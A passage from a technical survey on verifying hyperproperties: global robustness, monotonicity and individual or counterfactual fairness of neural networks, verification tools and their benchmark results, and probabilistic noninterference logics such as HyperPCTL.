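| Consistency between predictions | ∀x₁, …, xₖ. R(x₁, …, xₖ) → S(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) | k |

Local robustness involves two inputs, but it is a single-run property because a verifier can run the network on x₀ once and use the resulting label as a constant in the formula. Global robustness has no fixed x₀, so it is a 2-safety property. Proving local robustness for ten thousand test photographs does not prove it for a new one.

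A Lipschitz bound with constant K limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. It implies global robustness of scores for every ε, with δ = Kε. The fairness requirement that similar applicants get the same decision has the same form as global robustness, with a different notion of similarity.

### A small network that is not monotone

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two such neurons:

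f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 1)

Suppose that f is a credit score and x₁ is income, so the score should never fall when x₁ rises. At x₂ = 10 it does:

| x₁ | ReLU(2x₁ − 10) | ReLU(x₁ − 1) | f(x₁, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Raising x₁ from 2 to 3 lowers the output from −1 to −2, so the two runs together violate monotonicity. Neither run alone shows a violation, because a monotone network could produce either one. A network that always outputs −1 would produce the first run, and a network that always outputs −2 would produce the second.

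Monotonicity fails where the second neuron is active and the first is not, which happens when x₁ is between 1 and x₂/2. If x₂ ≤ 2, no such x₁ exists, and f is monotone in x₁. Up to x₁ = 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first neuron's output never decreases as x₁ increases. Beyond x₁ = 1, both neurons are active, and each unit increase in x₁ adds 2 to f through the first and subtracts 1 through the second.

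### Consistency between predictions

Monotonicity is a special case of the requirement that a model's outputs on related inputs be consistent with each other. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents a language called NOMOS for writing such requirements. In one example, a model that recognizes a blurred picture of a digit must also recognize the sharp original. This is not monotonicity, because no input coordinate measures blur, and blurring may change every pixel.

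Some requirements relate more than two runs. For example, a model that picks the better of two answers should prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Any two of these verdicts are compatible, so it takes three runs to show a violation, and the requirement is 3-safety.

Christakis and colleagues also give an example with 20 runs. A trained controller tries to land a simulated spacecraft ten times from one starting position and ten times from an easier one, using the same ten random seeds for each position. The easier start must produce at least as many successful landings. Comparing the runs seed by seed would need only two runs at a time, but it would be stricter, because a failure with one seed could no longer be offset by a success with another.

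NOMOS tests requirements rather than proving them. It picks an input, transforms it as the requirement prescribes, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. Christakis and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a model and a requirement, covering eight models, and found violations in 33. A model that rates hotel reviews violated all four of its requirements, including one that adding more complaints to a review must not make its rating more positive. The other 19 combinations passed every test, but the tests covered only a small part of the possible input pairs.

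### The product network

To prove a 2-safety requirement, one can apply self-composition to the network. For monotonicity in x₁, the construction works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the network with the same weights but separate variables.
2. Link their inputs, so that x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′.
3. Add the violation as a constraint on the outputs, f(x) > f(x′).
4. Give the result to a standard verifier as if it were one network with four inputs.

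If the verifier finds values that meet all the constraints, they are a counterexample, such as (2, 10) and (3, 10) above. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is monotone. The same method can check robustness, using different constraints.

Many verifiers accept only simple constraints, such as a range for each input and a sign for the output. Boetius and Leue, in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, therefore build the constraints into the network as extra layers. A small network at the front turns any point in a box into a correctly linked pair of inputs. For monotonicity it sends the smaller value of x₁ to the first copy and the larger to the second, which ReLU neurons can do because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A small network at the end computes f(x′) − f(x), which is negative exactly when the pair is a violation. (Their printed formula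 for monotonicity leaves the other inputs free to differ between the copies. Taken literally, it would force the output to ignore those inputs, so both copies should receive the same values.)

Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network satisfies the single-run property exactly when the original satisfies the hyperproperty. This shows that existing verifiers can be used for these problems, but Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work and did not test how large a network the verifiers can handle.

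### Bounds on each copy and bounds on the difference

Since a verifier cannot try every input, it computes ranges that are certain to contain each neuron's output. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, and when the verifier analyzes two copies of the network, the extra width can make a proof impossible.

For the same network f, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, we can ask how much the output can change if each input changes by at most 0.1. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 20 and the second between 0 and 9, so f lies between −9 and 20. The same range holds for the second copy, so these ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by 29. Even the true range of f, −4 to 11, allows a difference of 15. Both bounds are loose because the calculation doesn't use the fact that the two copies' inputs are close.

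Relational bounds track the differences between the copies instead. The input of the first neuron, 2x₁ − x₂, can change by at most 2 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The second neuron can change by at most 0.1, so the output changes by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.3. The bound is larger because it allows x₁ to rise for one neuron and fall for the other.

A verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ rises or stays the same, the first neuron's output changes by between −0.1 and 0.3 and the second's by between 0 and 0.1, so f changes by between −0.2 and 0.3. If x₁ falls, f changes by between −0.3 and 0.2, by symmetry. The two cases together bound the size of the change in f by 0.3, which is the exact maximum.

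*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this in a tool called SABRE. It starts with the relational bounds of an earlier tool, RaVeN. If these are too loose, SABRE picks the neuron whose split it estimates will tighten the final bound most. It then splits the problem into two cases, according to whether that neuron's input is larger in the first copy or the second, and splits again any case that remains unproved. Unlike an ordinary verifier's split on whether a single neuron is active, this split doesn't completely remove the approximation at the neuron, so SABRE may fail to prove a true requirement however long it runs.

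### Decision boundaries and confidence

Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy global robustness of labels, so no useful classifier does. If a classifier labels one input "cat" and another "dog", we can move from the first to the second in steps no longer than ε. The label must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step violate the requirement. This argument works for any positive ε, provided that all the inputs along the way are allowed.

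One remedy is to limit the change in scores instead of labels. Another is to let the network answer "not robust here" near a boundary. Athavale and colleagues, in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead ignore pairs in which the network is unsure about both inputs. A classifier usually converts its scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives label i the probability e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ). The confidence conf(f(x)) is the largest of these probabilities. For a threshold κ, the requirement becomes

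∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The network's confidence has to exceed the threshold on only one of the two inputs, so every input it classifies with confidence above the threshold must be more than ε away from any input with another label.

For example, suppose a classifier with one input x assigns "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) and "no" the rest, so its decision boundary is at x = 0. Let ε = 0.25. With κ = 0.6 the requirement fails, because the classifier is 69% confident of "yes" at x = 0.2 but labels x = −0.05 "no". With κ = 0.75 it holds, because an input x labelled "yes" can have a neighbour labelled "no" only if x ≤ 0.25, where the confidence is at most 73%.

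The result is only as meaningful as the confidence values. As Athavale and colleagues acknowledge, a network that is never confident trivially satisfies the requirement. A developer could therefore make a fragile classifier pass by dividing all its scores by a large number, which would lower its confidence without changing any labels or making it more robust.

### Proofs for networks of 50 neurons

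Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou, a verifier that handles only functions made of straight-line pieces. Softmax is not such a function, so they approximate it in two steps. They first compare each score only with the largest of the others, then replace the resulting S-shaped curve with 35 line segments. The first step is exact for two labels, but for n labels it can be off by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is about 0.17 for three labels and 0.33 for five.

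To remain sound, the method has to check the network at a lower threshold than the one it certifies. Certifying a three-label network at 0.95 means checking it at about 0.78. With ten labels the error reaches 0.5, so the check would have to start at 0.45, below the 0.5 that the soundness proof requires. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five labels.

They trained four networks of up to 50 neurons on tabular data about people, such as credit applicants and law students. The networks are tiny, but adding neurons did not make them more accurate. For the credit network, the tool found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75. Searching for the lowest threshold at which the proof succeeds took 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at every threshold tried above 0.5, and each proof took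 at most 50 seconds.

The slowest query took 171 minutes and tested whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change the network's prediction of whether they would reoffend. The tool proved that this change could not alter the prediction when the network's confidence was above 0.999, and it found a counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. The approximation does not settle the question for confidences between these two values.

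### Larger networks

Boetius and Leue recount that researchers in 2017 found that the verifiers of the time could not verify global robustness. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on networks with up to 9,518 neurons, and the number of problems it solved shows roughly what verifiers could handle in 2026. The last column counts only problems that RaVeN could not solve.

| Network | Neurons | Time limit | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
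|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 7 min | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 min | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 min | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 30–120 min | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30–120 min | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together the two tools solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. Splitting on differences usually worked much better than splitting on single neurons, which solved only 9 or 12 additional problems for the collision-avoidance network, depending on how the tool chose the neurons. The exception was the photographs, where splitting on single neurons solved 16 problems and SABRE only 5 when the two inputs had to be very close together.

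For the image networks, the tool also checks "global" robustness only in a small region, where both images lie within 2 to 12 brightness levels, out of 256, of one particular picture. It compares all pairs in that region that are close enough to each other, which is more than local robustness requires, but the proof does not apply to other pictures. The problems for the collision-avoidance network cover the much wider operating ranges of the original benchmark.

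Tools for single-run properties are tried on far larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for the collision-avoidance network. A network's inclusion does not mean that any tool can verify it. Most of the benchmarks concern single runs, but one set includes monotonicity over pairs of inputs, for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return.

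Comparing two different networks can be hard even when the question is simple. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that merges several networks and the relation between them into a single network that existing verifiers can check. When the team asked whether two networks with five inputs always give outputs within 0.125 of each other, every verifier they tried ran out of time.

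### Writing the requirement down

Most of these verifiers read requirements in a common format called VNN-LIB. Its first version could refer to only one run of one network, so, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, expressing a hyperproperty required special tooling. The usual workaround was to merge copies of the network into one file. The verifier then had no record that the two halves were the same network, so it could not reuse bounds from one half in the other. It was also checking a different file from the one the developer would deploy.

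Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, removes this restriction. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define its syntax and meaning, and name monotonicity and global robustness among its uses. After a line that gives the version, a query for the monotonicity of f in x₁ could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
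  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The line `equal-to f` specifies that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can share bounds between them. The assertions describe a counterexample to monotonicity, such as X = (2, 10) with U = (3, 10). Adding `(assert (<= X[1] 2.0))` rules out all counterexamples, so f is monotone for x₂ ≤ 2.

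The format can express a k-safety requirement with k declarations if its arithmetic can express the relation between the runs. The assertions contain no quantifiers, and the verifier only looks for inputs that satisfy all of them. The format therefore cannot express a requirement such as generalized noninterference, where a counterexample consists of some runs and the absence of another.

Deployed networks calculate with rounded numbers, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Rounding could therefore produce a violation in the deployed network that the proof ruled out. For this reason, Roy and colleagues require users to permit exact arithmetic explicitly by choosing the type `real` in the declarations.

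## Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness requirements compare averages across groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan, while individual fairness requirements compare two people at a time, as global robustness compares two inputs. The main disagreement is over which pairs of people a classifier has to treat alike.

### Similar people and flipped attributes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that similar people should get similar outcomes. Their classifier M may decide partly at random, so M(x) is a probability distribution over the outcomes for person x. A function d(x, y) specifies how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The requirement is

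∀x, y. D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

This requirement is a Lipschitz bound with K = 1. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, D can be the difference between the approval probabilities. Suppose d is 0.1 for two applicants, and the classifier approves one with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.85. The difference of 0.15 exceeds 0.1, which violates the requirement. A classifier that approves everyone with the same probability always satisfies the requirement. For a finite list of people, a linear program can find the fair classifier that minimizes the lender's expected loss.

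The other form of individual fairness needs no measure of similarity. It splits a person's record into a protected attribute a, such as sex, and all the other features x, and requires that changing only a never change the decision:

∀x, a, a′. f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

We can call this the flip test. It is noninterference with the protected attribute as the high input. It is also a special case of the first form, in which d is 0 for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and 1 for any other pair.

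Both requirements are 2-safety properties, because a violation can be shown with two runs but not with one. For the first form, a run has to record the approval probability. If it records only the decision, one approval and one rejection don't establish a violation, since both applicants may have had the same chance of approval.

A developer can pass the flip test by deleting the protected attribute from the inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness through unawareness and notes that it falls short because other features can carry the same information.

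### Carrying a change through to other features

Kusner and colleagues ask whether the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. Membership of another group might also have changed the person's income, address or test scores, so the answer depends on a causal model. Such a model has background factors U, which nothing else in the model causes, and equations that calculate each feature from its causes. Finding the counterfactual decision takes three steps:

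1. Infer U from the person's actual features.
2. Set the protected attribute A to its other value.
3. Keep U the same, recalculate every feature that depends on A, and apply the predictor to the result.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all x, a, a′ and y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction when A is set to a′. Both sides condition on the same evidence about the same person, so they use the same distribution of U.

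For example, suppose the only feature is X = U + 2A, where A is 0 or 1. One predictor outputs X and another outputs X − 2A. The table gives their outputs for two pairs of runs.

| Runs compared | Predictor X | Predictor X − 2A |
|---|---|---|
| X = 3 in both, with A = 1 and A = 0 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| U = 1 in both, with A = 0 and A = 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

The first row is the flip test, which the predictor X passes because it does not use A. The second row tests counterfactual fairness, which X fails because A affects X. The predictor X − 2A always equals U, so it is counterfactually fair, but it fails the flip test because changing A while holding X at 3 amounts to replacing a person with U = 1 by one with U = 3. Kusner and colleagues use a similar equation to show that people with the same X and different values of A differ in their background factors.

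In this model, the two requirements are almost incompatible. A predictor that passes the flip test ignores A, so it has the form h(X). Counterfactual fairness then requires h(u) = h(u + 2) for every u. If a higher X never lowers the score, h has to be constant between u and u + 2, and therefore constant everywhere. So a score that rises with X can meet one requirement but not both. The requirements do not conflict if the protected attribute affects no other feature, because recalculating those features then leaves them unchanged.

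In an insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour passes the flip test for race but overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness, so giving the model the protected attribute makes it fairer in the counterfactual sense.

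Counterfactual fairness can also be written as a 2-safety requirement over a larger system that includes the causal model. Each run records U, A, X and the prediction, and any two runs with the same U must have the same prediction. When the evidence leaves U uncertain, this is stricter than the definition, which only requires the two distributions of predictions to match. In practice nobody can record U, so a tester who has only applications and decisions cannot show a violation without assuming a model.

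Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affect all these scores, so they could not use any directly. One of their fair predictors estimates a hidden variable, the student's knowledge. The other uses only the part of each score that race and sex do not predict.

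| Predictor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Part of the scores that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors had errors 5% and 6% larger than the predictor that used all features. The predictor that left out race and sex was still unfair, because changing a student's race in the causal model shifted its predictions. Changing sex made little difference, since sex had little effect on the scores in the fitted model. These findings assume that the causal model is correct.

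### Who chooses the model and the measure

Data cannot fully settle which causal model is correct. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even if researchers can run experiments on every variable. The small example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that U is symmetric around 0, and replace the equation for X by

X = U if A = 0, and X = 2 − U if A = 1

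For each value of A, X has the same distribution as in the first model, so data from a survey or experiment that measures A and X cannot distinguish the two models. The predictor X − 2A was counterfactually fair under the first model, but it is unfair under the second, where it gives a person with U = 1 the value 1 if A = 0 and −1 if A = 1.

Kusner and colleagues reply that a causal model is a conjecture that can be revised when new data contradict it, and that a developer can require approximate fairness under several competing models at once. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that a causal model makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. This is an advantage over the flip test, which implicitly treats every other feature as a legitimate basis for a decision. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, so any guarantee of counterfactual fairness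 depends on the causal model.

Researchers also disagree about what it means to change somebody's race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible in practice. For instance, an experimenter can randomize the names on job applications to change the race that employers perceive. For systems that run over time, *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) shows how to decide counterfactual statements by translating them into HyperQPTL, once somebody has defined which runs are closest.

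The similarity measure in the first form of individual fairness raises the same problem. Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also note that lenders already use such measures, for example credit scores. Publishing them would at least let outsiders object. If a lender chose the measure alone, it could justify almost any difference in treatment by declaring two applicants dissimilar.

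The flip test avoids this choice by counting two people as similar only if they match in everything but the protected attribute, so it doesn't compare a man and a woman whose incomes differ by one dollar. Looser versions allow small differences in other features, but they have the same problem at decision boundaries as global robustness, so some add a confidence threshold.

### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

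Verification tools mostly check the flip test, since it needs neither a causal model nor a measure of similarity. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) first tried a leading robustness verifier on a network joined to a copy of itself. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness. Their tool, FairQuant, also calculates what share of the possible inputs is provably fair, because a single counterexample does not show whether unfairness is rare or common.

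The FairQuant paper gives the example of a network that decides whom to hire from an interview score of 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs that differ only in gender. The network hires anyone with an output above 0. FairQuant calculates a range for the output over all women and another over all men. If both ranges lie on the same side of 0, every pair is fair. At first the ranges are too wide to tell, so the tool splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men, so these 12 pairs, or 40%, are fair. After another split, the tool proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 are also fair, which brings the share to 60%. Some of the remaining pairs are unfair. For example, when the applicants have a score of 1 and three years of experience,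 the network hires the woman and rejects the man.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks on four datasets common in fairness research, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. Fairify, an earlier tool, solves exact logical constraints instead of calculating ranges.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Networks | Neurons in the largest | Proved fair by Fairify | Proved fair by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
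|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8 | 300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit | age | 5 | 124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult income | gender | 12 | 200 | under 1% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas reoffending | race | 7 | 10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, so none of them passes the flip test. The number of neurons was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to analyze. FairQuant classified every input of the Compas network with 10,000 neurons, proving 97.6% fair and the rest unfair, but left 75% of the inputs undecided for an income network with 200 neurons. This is probably because the Compas records have only 6 attributes, so there are fewer ways to split them. But the number of attributes cannot be the whole explanation, because the bank records have 16 and FairQuant also did well on them.

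These percentages are shares of possible records, not of people. The German credit dataset describes 1,000 people, but the input space of the networks trained on it has more than 435 trillion combinations of attributes, and FairQuant gives each combination the same weight. A network could therefore get a high score even if most real applicants fall in the unfair part. Kim and colleagues note that one could weight the combinations by how common they are.

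The exact share is easier to calculate for tree ensembles, which many practitioners prefer for tabular data. Each tree compares features with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, and the ensemble combines the values of the leaves. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the decision is the same throughout each box. Suppose one box contains women with incomes of 300 to 600, whom the model approves, and another contains men with incomes of 500 to 900, whom it rejects. If the boxes place no other limits on the applicants, every woman in the first box with an income of 500 to 600 is a counterexample.

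*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses a constraint solver to search for pairs of boxes that overlap in this way. Listing all the boxes would be impractical, since 50 trees with eight leaves each allow 8⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, although many of these are empty. During the search, the tool keeps a lower and an upper bound on the fair share. Zhao and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 trees on five datasets in 25 settings, including five for global robustness. The bounds met in all 25 settings, after 131 seconds on average. The splitting method behind FairQuant, adapted to trees, finished at most 9 settings within the ten-minute limit.

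### Training and repairing networks

Verification does not make an unfair network fairer. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start from a provably fair network and try to keep it fair during training. Their initial networks are easy to verify because they have small random weights and are not yet useful. Fairify proved one fair for each of six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, the method randomly replaces the value of the protected attribute in some records, with a probability chosen so that the updates should not favour any value.

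The trained networks had 124 hidden neurons. When Zhang and Sun flipped the protected attribute in every test record, none of the networks' decisions changed. The table compares these networks with ordinarily trained ones, for one attribute per dataset.

| Dataset and attribute | Decisions that survive a flip after ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
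| Law school, gender | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Health, gender | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Bank, age | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| Credit, gender | 87.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Compas, race | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Census, gender | 96.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

Except on Compas, fairness cost almost no accuracy. On the census data, training took 122 seconds, only 2% longer than ordinary training.

Zhang and Sun conclude that the trained networks are fair for every possible input, but they show only that an update preserves fairness in expectation, using a linear approximation that is accurate only for small updates. Suppose a protected attribute, coded as −1 or 1, affects the output only through a weight w that starts at 0. Randomizing the attribute can make the expected change in w zero, but a batch of 64 records will usually move w slightly. The network then depends on the attribute, and some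 decisions near the boundary may change when the attribute is flipped. The tests are good evidence that this is rare, but a proof would require verifying the final network. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, a network trained without the protected attribute, which would pass the flip test by construction.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that modifies an already trained network. ProF takes 100 training records and, from each one, forms a set of records that differ only in the protected attribute. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that the records in each set produce similar values inside the network. It then solves for a change to the last layer that provably gives all the records in each of the 100 sets the same decision.

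The proof covers only those 100 sets, but the improvement extended beyond them. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the share of records whose decision could change by flipping the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, compared with 3.02% for the best competing method. The repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. When Ma and colleagues protected two attributes at once, the share of such records fell from 26.26% to 1.85%.

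### What comparing pairs leaves out

A classifier can treat every pair of similar people alike and still give two groups very different results. Dwork and colleagues give an example with a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Suppose there are 100 people, and the similarity measure divides them by credit score into two clusters. Under this measure, people in the same cluster are almost identical, and people in different clusters are as different as possible.

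| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9 | 1 |
| Majority | 9 | 81 |

A lender may show good loan offers to the second cluster and poor ones to the first. No two similar people get different offers, but 90% of the majority see the good offer and only 10% of the minority do. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap in outcomes between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the least total distance that people would have to move to make one group distributed like the other. Here 80% of the minority would have to move from one cluster to the other, a distance of 1, so the gap can reach 0.8. A hostile lender could replace the poor offer with an insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority and few others.

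One answer is statistical parity, which requires each outcome to be equally common in both groups. Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a sufficient definition of fairness, because a firm can meet it by deliberately choosing unqualified members of the minority and can later cite their failures. They suggest enforcing parity between the groups while still requiring that similar people within each group be treated similarly, and relaxing that requirement across groups as little as possible. Another option is to change the similarity measure so that the strongest members of both groups count as similar. This makes sense if unequal opportunities have held down one group's scores.

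Parity is a different kind of hyperproperty from the flip test. Like a limit on mean response time, it depends on all the runs together. Unless the population is fixed, further decisions can always restore parity. No pair of decisions is enough to show that parity is violated, so fairness monitors have to estimate it statistically.

Counterfactual fairness is closer to parity than the flip test is. If a predictor depends only on background factors, and these have the same distribution in both groups, then its predictions also have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. But parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose a background factor U is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each group, and a lender approves people with U = 1 in one group and people with U = 0 in the other. Half of each group gets a loan, but every decision would have been different if the applicant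 had belonged to the other group. Researchers disagree about how far the two ideas coincide in general. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues against an earlier claim that they are basically the same.

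## Probabilistic noninterference and logics for stochastic systems

Generalized noninterference depends only on which outputs are possible, so a system that outputs its secret bit with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1 satisfies it. But if both secrets were equally likely at first, an observer who sees a 1 can be 90% sure that the secret is 1. If three runs with the same secret all output 1, the odds that the secret is 1 rise to 729 to 1.

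Observational determinism rejects this system, but it also rejects one that ignores the secret and outputs the result of a fair coin toss. The two systems differ only in how often each output occurs for each secret. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires that high inputs not affect the probability distribution of low observations.

Let p be the probability that the output equals the secret. The system then outputs 1 with probability p if the secret is 1, and with probability 1 − p if the secret is 0. These are equal only when p = 0.5, so noninterference holds only there. At p = 0.1 the system leaks as much as at 0.9, because the observer can simply invert the output. At p = 0.51 it still violates the requirement, although a single output reveals almost nothing. (Differential privacy is a relaxation that tolerates small differences.)

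### Secrets that arrive during a run

The weaker of the two versions of probabilistic noninterference concerns only the secret at the start. It requires that any two initial states that look the same to the low observer lead to the same distribution over everything the observer sees afterwards.

Gray's original definition applies at every step. Let H, L and O be the high inputs, low inputs and low outputs so far. For every such history with positive probability,

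P(next output | H, L, O) = P(next output | L, O)

In other words, learning the secrets would not help anyone who has watched the public side of the run to predict the next output.

Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, write this as

```
P( G ( P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]) ) ) = 1
```

The square brackets mean "given the history up to now". The formula means that with probability 1, at every step, the history of h gives no information about the next output beyond what the histories of l and o give.

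They point out that a system can conceal its initial secret and still leak later ones. Suppose a system receives a new secret bit at every step, each a fair coin toss. Its first output is a coin toss, and every later output repeats the secret from the step before, except that the initial secret is never output. Whatever the initial secret was, the outputs look like a series of fair coin tosses, so the weaker version holds. But an observer can read every secret after the first. The formula is false because the next output can be predicted with certainty from the history of h, but only with probability 1/2 without it.

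A subtler leak comes from reusing an encryption key. Suppose the system flips two secret bits if a random key bit is 1, leaves both unchanged if it is 0, and outputs the results. Each output alone is a fair coin toss. If the second secret is also a fair coin toss, the pair of outputs has the same distribution whatever the first secret is. The weaker version holds again, but the observer learns whether the two secrets are equal. The formula detects this at the second output, because the first secret and the first output together determine the key.

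The logic can also condition on a complete infinite run of one part of a system, such as its environment. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), fails here because any particular infinite run typically has probability zero. The logic instead uses disintegration, a construction from probability theory that here amounts to conditioning on longer and longer prefixes of the run and taking the limit, which exists for almost every run.

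Nested probability operators can distinguish between two systems that both fail 5% of the time. Suppose one fails with probability 0.05 in every environment, while the other fails half the time in a tenth of the environments and never in the rest. The formula P(P(bad | env) > 0.4) > 0.05 holds only for the second system. The outer probability is over environments, and the inner one is over the system's behavior in a given environment.

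### HyperPCTL on Markov chains

The first temporal logic for probabilistic hyperproperties was HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, defined for Markov chains. A Markov chain is a graph of states in which every transition has a fixed probability. HyperLTL quantifies over runs, but HyperPCTL quantifies over states, because each state determines a whole distribution of runs that start there. A formula can then compare probabilities as numbers:

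```
∀s. ∀s′. (init_s ∧ init_s′) → P(F a_s) = P(F a_s′)
```

The formula holds if the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled *a* is the same from every initial state. In one of the paper's examples, the first initial state leads directly to *a* with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.2 to a state from which *a* follows with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.44. The second leads to *a* directly with probability 0.3 and indirectly with probability 0.7 · 0.2, which also gives 0.44, so the formula holds. If the initial states encode different secrets, an observer who sees only whether the system reaches *a* learns nothing about the secrets.

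A classic program with two threads fails such a test:

```
thread 1:  while h > 0 do h := h - 1;  l := 2
thread 2:  l := 1
```

At each step a fair coin decides which thread runs next. The final value of the public variable l is 1 only if thread 1 finishes before thread 2 starts. With h = 0, thread 1 has two steps, the loop test and the assignment, so this happens with probability 1/4. With h = 5 it has twelve steps, and the probability falls to 1/4,096. Both final values remain possible for every h, so only the probabilities reveal the secret. (The paper misprints the second case, giving both outcomes a probability of 1/4,096.)

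Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour also give a general formula for noninterference, which compares two independent runs step by step and requires that l always be equally likely to be true at the next step in both. This is stricter than either definition above. Suppose a program with no secret tosses a coin once and outputs the result forever. If two runs get different results, one is certain to output 1 from then on and the other 0. The program therefore violates the formula, even though it has nothing to leak. Comparing the probabilities of complete outcomes, as in the thread example, avoids this problem.

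Checking a fixed HyperPCTL formula on a Markov chain takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. The algorithm uses self-composition, with one copy of the chain for each quantified state. The problem is PSPACE-hard in the length of the formula.

### Choices without probabilities

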